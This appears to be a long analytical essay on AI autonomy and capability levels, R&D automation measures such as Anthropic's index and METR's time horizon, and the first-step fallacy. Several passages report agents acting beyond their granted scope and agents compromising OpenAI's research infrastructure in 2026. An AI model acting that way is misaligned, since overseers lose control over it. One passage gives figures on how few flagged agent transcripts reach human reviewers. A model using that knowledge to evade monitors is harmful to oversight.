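Capability levels run from C1 to C5 and permission levels from A1 to A5. A reviewer first rates capability, which sets the highest permission available, so a C3 system can't go above A3. The reviewer then asks whether the risk is acceptable and lowers the permission until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the system.

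Zheng and colleagues describe two deployments. The first system finds gaps in drilling data, works out what caused them and starts jobs to fill them. They rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers with oil-field decisions that draw on about 20,000 written field reports a year. They rate it C3 and allow it A2, so it gives advice and people act, because putting equipment of the wrong size down a well is hard to undo.

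Other researchers deliberately combine autonomy and capability in a single scale. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels, meant to link autonomy, capability and responsibility, for agents that manage and analyse data. At L2, an agent carries out steps in a process that people designed. At L3, it designs the process under supervision. At L4, it is reliable enough to find and fix problems by itself, so it needs no supervision, and at L5 it invents new methods. This is a reasonable order for developing agents, but the scale has no level for an unreliable agent that someone has left unsupervised.

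### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale is mostly about capability. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the five stages from an internal document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do an organisation's work.

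PYMNTS, also citing Bloomberg, adds that stage 2 means solving problems as well as a person with a doctorate and stage 3 means acting for a user over several days. OpenAI showed the scale to its staff on 9 July 2024 and placed itself at stage 1, close to stage 2. According to Quartz, executives could change the levels after feedback from employees, investors and the board.

The stages describe different things. Stage 1 is a way of interacting, stage 2 is a standard of problem-solving, and stage 5 is an amount of work. Only stage 3 is about acting on someone's behalf, and its definition doesn't cover whether that person approves each step. There is also no obvious reason for the order, since a system might help with an invention in a single conversation without acting alone for days.

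Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, wondered where AGI fell on OpenAI's five-stage scale. OpenAI had defined AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but none of the stages is defined that way.

### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose a programmer uses a current coding agent to replace an outdated payments library throughout a large program. The agent can read the code, edit files, run commands and test the result. During the day, she approves every edit and command. At six o'clock she switches on automatic approval and goes home, and the agent continues the same task until morning, using the same model and tools.

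*Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, defines autonomy levels for such agents. The levels run from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys code unattended. The table applies these levels and the earlier schemes to the two arrangements.

| Scale | Approval for every action | Alone overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, performance and generality | Depends on test results | No change |
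| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 or L2 | L4 or L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.2 | A.3 or A.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, goal complexity and generality | At least GC.4 and G.3 | No change |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | No change |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A4 |
| *Soei* | L1 | L2 or higher |
| OpenAI's stages | 3 | No change |

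Only the ratings that concern the programmer's part in the work change.

The daytime arrangement belongs at L1 or L2 on the user-role scale, depending on who does the planning, because the agent has to ask before every action. Although the programmer approves things and L4 is called "approver", an L4 agent has much more autonomy. It asks only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.

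A coding agent that runs overnight is at L4 if it stops and waits for the programmer when it needs a password it doesn't have, and at L5 if it finds another way to finish the job. On the *Soei* scale, it reaches L2 if it hands its edits back for review in the morning, and L4 only if it is allowed to deploy the new code by itself. Knowing that an agent ran overnight is therefore not enough to determine its level on either scale.

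Efficacy isn't in the table because the agent doesn't fit any of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three environments: simulated, physical, and "mediated", where every effect on the world passes through a person. By day the agent's environment is arguably mediated, since the programmer approves each action. At night the agent might change a live payments system with no person in between, but it still doesn't handle physical objects.

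The levels that change don't measure how much damage the agent could do. If it works overnight on a separate copy of the code, the programmer can throw the copy away. But if it has access to the live customer database, one bad command could do permanent damage, even if she approved it.

Real users move between these arrangements. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40 percent.

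Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still watching and had changed how they supervised. They may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, an autonomy level based only on the approval setting would be the same for two people with the same setting, even if one watches the screen and the other is asleep.

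### Whether autonomy belongs to the system or to its deployment

The schemes disagree about what "autonomy" describes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as a capacity to act without external direction or control, which makes it sound like a property of the system, although they accept that a system's profile changes with its deployment. Feng and colleagues treat it as a decision by the developer. Anthropic calls it "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", which the model, the user and the product all shape.

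A capable system under close supervision shows the difference between defining autonomy as a capacity and defining it by deployment. ExxonMobil's data system could plan and carry out its own repairs, but a person supervises it, so it has a lot of autonomy under the first definition and less under the second. Someone who wants to know what the system might do to the data tonight needs the definition based on deployment. The definition based on capacity helps answer what would happen if the company removed the supervisor, but the word "capability" already covers that.

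A weak system left to run unsupervised is a harder case. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports on agents that could send email, run commands and manage files. It uses a scale by the researcher Mirsky that goes up to L5. L2 agents carry out well-defined sub-tasks, and L3 agents can also recognise when a situation is beyond them and hand control to a person. The agents in the study acted without help but couldn't reliably recognise such situations, so the paper rates them L2.

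On a scale of user involvement, an agent like that would rate near the top if nobody were supervising it. The low rating describes its abilities fairly, but it could be dangerous as a description of the situation, because a manager who sees "Level 2" may assume that a person is checking the work. The agent's weakness lowers its level and also makes the lack of supervision more worrying.

It therefore seems better to use autonomy levels to describe the deployment and to rate capability separately. On Zheng and colleagues' scales, the capable system under close supervision might be C4 and A2, and the weak one left unsupervised might be C2 and A4. Their rules wouldn't permit the second combination, because a system's capability limits how much autonomy it may be given. An owner can ignore those rules, but the two ratings together would at least make the mismatch visible, which neither would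 alone.

The cap is too strict for simple jobs. The calculator agent that runs all day in the background would probably be C1, which limits it to A1, where a person has to call it for each task. Yet it may be completely reliable at arithmetic, and there is little reason to require a person each time. Zheng and colleagues say elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with the cap. Their capability levels measure how elaborate a system's planning is, but an unattended system needs to be reliable at its particular job.

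A decent objection to treating autonomy purely as a design decision is that the intermediate levels also depend on the agent's skill. A developer can easily build an agent that asks about everything, or one that never asks, but the levels in between require an agent that asks at the right moments. Feng and colleagues themselves list as an open problem how an L4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right times. A different model with identical settings might ask less and so have more autonomy.

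This objection shows that the model is part of the deployment, but it doesn't make autonomy a property of the model, because the programmer can still change the level at six o'clock without modifying the software.

Feng and colleagues' proposed evaluation has the same problem. Testers run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is L5. If not, they increase the user's help until it passes, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. This works for a strong agent that must wait for approval, because the agent stalls without its user and gets a lower level.

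The test can misclassify a weak agent. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent, and the agent succeeds on 40 percent of tasks alone and 85 percent with a collaborator. The test rates it L2, even if its developers designed it to run alone and its owner never looks at it. With a threshold of 35 percent, the same agent would be L5. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is useful but closer to capability than to the design decision the levels are supposed to describe.

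### Granting and withdrawing a level

In 2026, some agents acted beyond the scope people had given them, so an assigned level doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. Several of the proposals therefore include some form of checking, which the driving standard lacks.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute, certify an agent's level of autonomy. A developer would submit the agent with evidence that it operates at a certain level and no higher, and the body would run private tests before issuing a certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, since either can affect when the agent consults its user.

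In *Soei*, an agent earns a separate level for each class of task by meeting set standards on tests. It might have L2 for small bug fixes but only L1 for database changes. If it later does worse, for example after a model upgrade, it automatically loses the level. Unlike a carmaker's Level 4, such a level gives some information about performance, but only for the tasks in the tests.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores an agent by inspecting the code that connects the model to its tools, which takes less work than running the agent. This fits the view that autonomy is a matter of design, because an inspector can find an approval step in the code. Feng and colleagues think the method is useful as a first check but misses how the agent and its user interact. For example, the code can contain an approval step that the user may repeatedly click through without reading.

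## Using levels and related measures to track progress

If a company reports that its agents were at level 3 last year and are at level 4 now, this is evidence that the agents have improved only if three things are true. Other raters must give the same agents the same levels. A higher level must reflect more ability, not just that the company stopped checking the work. And the agents must be doing the same tasks under the same conditions in both years, because an agent can also reach a higher level by moving to easier work.

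AI companies have started to publish measures that can be checked against these conditions. Most of these measures concern research and development (R&D) on AI itself. Many experts expect AI to improve much faster once it can do this work without people, so they want to know how close that is.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic built a prototype measure of the first, called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" less than 1 percent of the company's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent.

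The specific meaning of "led" comes from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. O*NET, a database that economists use to study automation, breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too vague to be much use here. One of them, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale that Anthropic adopted as levels AL0 to AL5.

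| Level | AI's part in the task | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up | Works as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of it and reviews everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large pieces | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
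| AL5, "autonomous" | Does all of it | Little or nothing |

One task on Epoch AI's list is watching a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong. At AL1, an engineer might ask the AI what an error message means. At AL3, the AI reads the logs and writes a repair while the engineer decides what to try next. At AL4, the engineer asks the AI to keep the run healthy, corrects the AI now and then, and approves the repair. At AL5, the AI detects the fault, repairs it and restarts the run while the engineer is asleep. Anthropic found no work at AL5 in any area it measured.

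### Whether raters would agree

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for this kind of measurement and that having AI systems evaluate work produced by AI is risky.

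The line between AL3 and AL4 is especially hard to draw. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model got worse at arithmetic. Claude runs a dozen tests and follows a wrong lead, the researcher redirects it twice, and it finds the cause. One rater could call this AL4 because Claude did most of the work from a general request, while another could call it AL3 because the researcher made the two decisions that mattered. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective.

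Small disagreements of this kind would change the index considerably. If over 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above and 26 percent is at AL4, then at least 64 percent is at AL3. A slightly more generous rater who moved one in ten of those AL3 items up to AL4 would raise the index from 26 to about 32 percent, and a slightly stricter one could lower it by as much. To produce the whole rise since February, though, raters would have had to judge a quarter of the company's research work differently than before. That seems unlikely, so it is more believable that the index rose than that it rose by exactly this much.

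Companies could survey their staff instead, but surveys have their own problems. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, how coarse the questions were and how Anthropic framed them. Its own past research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Work records at least don't depend on staff remembering how much time an agent saved them.

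A better check is to let outsiders examine the evidence. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have, and they would monitor these metrics as part of their job. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how hard this is. METR had extensive access, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its general conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but nobody else can rate the same evidence to see whether they agree.

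### Whether a higher level means more ability

Epoch AI's autonomy levels, like others, can change while the models stay the same. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated on slowing down. Such an agreement would not make Claude less able to do research.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August it moved work with its Astra model into more secure environments, and the computing power allocated to one kind of training for models of that class fell by a further 59 percent in a week. An automation index calculated for those weeks could easily have fallen even if the models were as capable as before.

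A rating can also be too low. AL4 requires a person to approve the work, but as with coding agents, that person may approve it without reading it, and the records may not show this. The work is then rated AL4 but is AL5 in practice.

The number of agents makes this a real worry. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate automated system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they don't replace the researchers who check whether an agent's results are right. But the figures show that the people responsible for catching misbehaviour look directly at very little of what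 the agents do.

The index still plausibly contains some information about ability, because researchers under pressure to get results wouldn't keep handing work to an agent that returned it full of mistakes. At OpenAI, for example, posts to one of the main internal help channels declined, and a team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because attendance had fallen. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. People seem to have stopped asking their colleagues because the agents were giving good enough answers.

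CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a workshop the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, describes two readings of the growing use of AI in research. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers have always used. A rising share at AL4 fits both readings, so it does little to show which is right. Reaching AL5 would help to distinguish between them, because an AI would then have to find the problem, decide what work to do, test a solution and put it into use without human involvement.

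### Whether the work stays the same

The index is the share of tasks that AI leads, so it can rise because AI takes over existing tasks or because the mix of work changes. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks in February and AI leads one of them. By August, agents are so cheap to run that staff have added 34 new tasks, such as extra checks on old experiments, and AI leads all 34. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, so the index has risen from 1 to 26 percent even though AI hasn't taken over any tasks that people used to do.

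The mix of research work is clearly changing, though this doesn't show that Anthropic's increase came about this way. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company's records began in January 2025, partly because it had more computing power. Epoch AI also expects some tasks to disappear. If agents can share their findings directly, nobody may need to write a memo summarising them, and a fixed list of tasks would still count that work after it had disappeared.

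How tasks are weighted matters as much as the mix. A team might spend 60 hours a week coding and 40 hours planning. AI then takes over the coding, which now needs only five hours of supervision, and the team spends the other 95 hours on planning. Weighted by staff time, AI leads 5 percent of the work. If the coding still counts as the 60 hours it would take by hand, AI leads 60 of 155 hours, or about 39 percent. Weighting by staff time oddly makes a task count for less the more labour AI saves on it.

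A share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and AI did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the AL3 work, or smaller, because experiments have to wait for computing power. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The absence of AL5 work does little to rule out such a speedup.

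### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself a milestone instead of a scale, announcing that it would have an "automated research intern" by the following September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has met this goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

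The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an intern that finishes most such tasks and one that finishes a few could both meet it. OpenAI does publish some evidence on success. It used an AI classifier to sort researchers' tasks by how long a person would need and to judge whether the agent had succeeded, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

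More than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved an intervention, so the rate at which agents succeeded on their own was less than half the overall success rate for tasks of this length. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of these tasks successfully on their own, however high the overall success rate was.

The agents might have succeeded without intervention. A researcher may step in because she has changed her mind about what she wants or is impatient with an agent that would have got there eventually. The figure also covers six months, so it includes older models. Still, tasks that take a person several days probably need at least as much steering as tasks that take one day. "Under human direction" is therefore an important part of the definition. OpenAI itself says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

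OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A researcher who runs four agents on the same bug and discards three of the answers raises the ratio as much as one who gives them four different bugs.

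OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be combined, either. Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI defines an agent as a system that completes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines it as one in which a model directs its own process and use of tools. The companies also used different parts of Epoch AI's work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch's list of research activities, while Anthropic used Epoch's scale to rate how much of the work AI did.

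### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids several of these problems by testing models on fixed tasks. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself might finish or fail in ten minutes.

To estimate it, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, which range from very short to very long. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and records which ones it completes. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. One way of writing this curve is

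*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen. With *h* at four hours and *k* at 1, a model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. A second model with the same horizon but *k* at 2 succeeds on 94 percent of the one-hour tasks and 6 percent of the sixteen-hour ones. Someone with only short jobs to assign would much prefer the second model, which is one reason to also report the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

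As a measure of progress, the horizon meets all three conditions better than a level does. Judging whether a program passes its tests depends less on opinion than judging whether an AI "led" the work. Nobody can raise the horizon by removing an approval step. As long as METR keeps the same tasks, changes in the mix of work can't affect the result. The horizon is also continuous, so it can show improvement that wouldn't appear on a six-level scale. If a model's horizon rises from one hour to three, the gain is measurable even if users supervise the model exactly as before.

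Some evidence suggests that task length also matters outside METR's tests. In data on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The pattern is similar to METR's, though the measurement differs because users choose what to ask for and can help along the way.

The main difficulty now is that the tasks are nearly too easy to measure the latest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. This is the time a skilled person would need for the tasks, although Anthropic describes it as how long the model can work. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

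Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours, and *k* is known to be 1. By the formula, a model that completes six of the ten has a horizon of 24 hours, and one that completes seven has a horizon of about 37 hours. One lucky success can add 13 hours to the estimate because the 50 percent point lies beyond any task the model attempted. Real estimates also use the shorter tasks, but the same problem remains when a model passes nearly all of them. A result of "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound, and two models with that result could have very different horizons.

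The other difficulty is that a test needs a clear criterion for success, so it will tend to exclude work that lacks one. Epoch AI contrasts training a small, old language model for a new purpose, which makes a good test task, with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, which has no clear criterion for success. It calls the wider danger "streetlighting", after the man who searches for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

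This may explain much of the gap between METR's result and OpenAI's. On METR's set tasks, another company's model succeeds half the time at a task length of 16 hours or more. At OpenAI, agents finished fewer than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks without someone stepping in. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models differ and OpenAI's figures go back to January. But the 16-hour figure probably doesn't mean that a person could leave an agent alone with any job for two working days and have an even chance of finding it done.

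### Horizons in other domains

A horizon is also specific to a kind of task. When METR compared several domains in 2025, it found that the models of that time had much shorter horizons for operating a computer through its screen than for coding or mathematics. The comparison also included driving, where Tesla's software was improving more slowly.

Driving doesn't fit the method very well, because a long drive mostly repeats the same task. An eight-hour programming task may contain a design problem that never comes up in a ten-minute one, but the eighth hour on a motorway is much like the first. If a car needs help at random, at an average rate of λ times an hour, its chance of completing a drive of *t* hours without help is e^(−λ*t*), and its 50 percent horizon is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69/λ. A car that needs help once in 10 hours on average has a horizon of about 7 hours, while one that needs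 it once in 10,000 hours has a horizon of about 6,900 hours, which is longer than any journey.

The second car does the same task as the first with fewer mistakes, whereas a coding model with a longer horizon can usually do harder tasks. A seven-hour horizon would be impressive for an agent whose work someone can check afterwards, but dangerously short for a driverless taxi. Comparing horizons across domains is therefore misleading, although comparing how fast they grow in each domain can still be useful.

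### Objections to the ladder itself

Critics of the driving levels object that numbering them makes more autonomy look like progress, whatever its purpose. People who see levels from 0 to 5 tend to assume that automation increases steadily, that each step directly replaces some human work, and that the process ends when no people are involved. They then treat the top level as the goal without any argument for it. In 2017 John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, told conferences that fully self-driving cars had arrived. The next year he said he wasn't sure Level 5 would ever be achieved and thought it rather silly to think about. Both statements can be true if "fully self-driving" means driving without help in some places, but a listener who sees Level 5 as the goal would hear the second as an admission of failure.

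Measuring progress by levels can also affect what engineers work on. If progress means a car that needs less help, the obvious investments are better sensors and more computing power inside the car. Better maps, roads that communicate with vehicles, and simpler junctions might make journeys just as safe, but they don't look like progress up the levels. London's Docklands Light Railway has served passengers very well without drivers on board since 1987, but it is almost no evidence of progress in AI because it uses fairly simple automation on tracks that nothing else can enter.

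The objection is right about driving levels but weaker against Anthropic's index. Anthropic publishes the index partly as a warning, because it thinks AI that builds AI could become harder to understand and control. A reader who shares that concern can treat a rising number as bad news. But readers can't tell from the number alone whether the rise is good, and Anthropic, which also sells the model, has some interest in how they interpret it.

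In 2012, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that people often misread levels to mean that a machine operates at a single level and that autonomy is simply handing a whole task to a computer. Parasuraman and colleagues had already separated the functions within a task, but autonomy also varies with the phase of the task. A drone might fly to an area by itself, wait for an operator to choose what to photograph, and then land by itself.

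AI research has the same structure. At OpenAI, agents write a lot of the research code and increasingly monitor training runs, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of their output. A single figure for the whole process would combine work that agents do routinely with work they rarely do. A company could easily improve on this by publishing a separate figure for each of Epoch AI's six categories. These figures would show whether AI had come to lead in building and running experiments while people still decided which ones to run. They would also show a change in who makes those decisions, which matters much more for control than AI doing another few percent of the coding.

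The usual defense of levels is that regulators and buyers need something simple. Few people will read ratings for sixty tasks, and those who do may disagree about which tasks matter. A coarse scale at least gives everyone the same terms. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules, for example, rely on the driving levels. A hospital choosing between two programs can learn from their levels whether a doctor has to approve each result, then ask about accuracy separately.

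This is a good defence of levels as a way of sorting systems, but a weaker defence of them as a measure of progress, because a regulator's categories work best when they stay fixed and few systems cross between them. Rules that depend on a level also give companies a reason to care which level they get. If a government required outside inspection of all research at AL4, a laboratory that wanted to avoid inspection could have its staff approve a few more steps and rate the work AL3.

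## The argument over narrow success and general competence

When a company's taxis drive themselves around one city, or AI comes to lead a quarter of a laboratory's research, people draw conclusions about work that nobody has tested yet. They usually reason like this:

1. A system succeeds at task A.
2. A person who succeeds at A can usually do B and C too.
3. So the system can do B and C, or is on the way to them.

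Suppose A is driving in Phoenix, B is driving in Boston and C is driving in snow. A person who drives well in Phoenix could probably cope in Boston, even in snow. But premise 2 is about people and the conclusion is about a machine, so the argument needs another assumption. The conclusion that the car can already do B and C assumes that abilities that occur together in people also occur together in machines. The conclusion that the car is on the way to doing them assumes that the kind of work that achieved A will eventually achieve B and C. Either assumption could be true without the other.

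### Judging machines by a rule for people

People constantly judge strangers from small samples. Brooks (2017), a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, gives the example of asking for directions in a foreign city. If the person answers confidently in our language and the directions make sense, it seems worth asking them how to pay on the bus as well. If a customer asks for an electrical fitting and a shop assistant sends them to the garden tools, they will ask somebody else where the bathroom fixtures are. These judgments work because people have long experience of other people, and they also know the exceptions. Someone who can drive a manual car can almost certainly drive an automatic, but the reverse is a riskier guess, especially about a North American.

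Brooks thinks people go wrong when they apply this rule to machines. In 2017, software could correctly label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who gave that label would also know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and that a three-month-old can't play. The software could only label more photographs. Brooks had already made the same complaint about chess programs in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). They played better than any person but couldn't explain what made a type of move good, so a learner could use them only as sparring partners.

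The Frisbee example is out of date, since a current chatbot that accepts photographs can answer those questions. But anyone who inferred that the 2017 software had such knowledge was wrong. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still listed confusing performance with competence among the errors most relevant to present-day hype about AI.

A machine's success at A can still be some evidence of wider competence. How much depends on how easily a system without the competence could have succeeded anyway. Suppose one in ten candidates has broad competence, and 90 percent of those pass a test of task A. If the candidates are people, perhaps 3 percent of the rest pass. If they are machines that engineers built for task A, perhaps 60 percent of the rest pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate who passes has broad competence is

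(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*),

where *f* is the pass rate among candidates without it. This comes to 77 percent for a person and 14 percent for a machine. The figures are invented, but they show how the same result can be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a machine.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect *f* to be high for machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that would have helped them learn many other things. A machine can play well without that general ability, because its programmers can build in knowledge of the game, which Chollet calls priors, or give it an enormous amount of practice. He says that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with priors and data.

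Chollet therefore separates skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a task. Intelligence is how efficiently it turns its priors and experience into new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has encountered before. Two systems with equal skill can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a hundred games to learn and the other needed a hundred million.

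His simplest illustration is a program that stores a long list of game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one on the list and plays that move. With a long enough list it could beat anyone at a video game, but no matter how long the list was, it wouldn't help with a situation unlike any on it. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had a weakness of this kind. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. After training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, it beat top players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

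Chollet describes several degrees of generalization, meaning the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its makers settled in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local, or "robustness" | New cases of a familiar kind, after many similar examples | Software that tells cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen |
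| Broad, or "flexibility" | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers didn't foresee | A Level 5 car, or a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People |

The Level 5 car is a good example of broad generalization because nobody could list every situation it would meet. Driving a Level 4 taxi in one city is an easier problem, because its makers can map every street and record the same junctions thousands of times. Local generalization might be enough for it to drive very well there, so an excellent record in that city could come from either local or broad generalization. Even a Level 5 car could only drive, which is far less than people can do.

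In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI arguably hadn't reached broad generalization. He also accepted that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done. A robotaxi passenger crossing town has no reason to care whether the car's skill came from large amounts of training data. It matters when the company cites that trip as evidence of how the system would perform in other cities or other jobs.

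A harder problem is how to measure the generalization he cares about. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique of his paper, questions whether anybody can measure it at all. It is certainly very difficult to say how much relevant experience a model trained on much of the public web has had with a given task. But a rough comparison doesn't need an exact figure. If two models trained on the same data and one does better on tasks invented afterwards, that one probably generalizes better.

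### The first-step fallacy

People can accept that a system can't yet do B and C and still mistake its success at A for a step towards them. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), the linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for this mistake, which he had seen in machine translation.

Bar-Hillel's *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) describes the field's early success. By 1952, researchers had simulated by hand a program that looked up each Russian word in a dictionary. With time and effort, an expert in the text's subject could usually make sense of the resulting English. Researchers then made progress with grammar and idioms and enlarged the dictionary, so it was natural to expect that further work would remove the remaining errors.

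Bar-Hillel had come to believe that they wouldn't, because translators resolve ambiguities with knowledge that isn't in the text. In the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", the grammar doesn't settle whether the protons are slow too, but a physicist usually knows. Asia Times (2020) quotes his best-known example, from 1960, in which a boy finds his toy box "in the pen". Readers know that a toy box won't fit in a writing pen, so they infer that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could work this out.

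Bar-Hillel also doubted that readable output was as close to the goal as it looked. If a hundred scientists each need six minutes to read a page in a good translation and twelve in the machine's version, the machine saves a translator about two hours but adds ten hours to the total reading time. He thought these figures favored machine translation, since one report gave a much higher estimate of the extra reading time.

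Bar-Hillel was right that dictionary programs would fall short, but wrong that no imaginable program could do better. Current chatbots have no trouble with his toy box example. They learned from vast amounts of text and are not improved versions of the programs he criticised. In 1962 he dismissed the idea of translating with machines that learn as premature at best. The early success of dictionary programs was poor evidence that they would reach the goal, and their later failure gave little reason to think other methods would fail too.

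The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the term to AI as a whole. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, he attacks the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

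A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon does get a few metres closer, so a measure of its progress would go up, but it fails because the tree has a top. The analogy is a good warning about measures, but it counts against a particular method only if there is some reason to think that method has a limit too. Critics can also misjudge where the limits are. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed Dreyfus for arguing, by Papert's account, that a computer-controlled mechanical arm was unlikely to move fast enough for ping-pong. A task that machines do badly now may be permanently beyond them or may just need faster machines.

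### Mitchell's objection to the continuum

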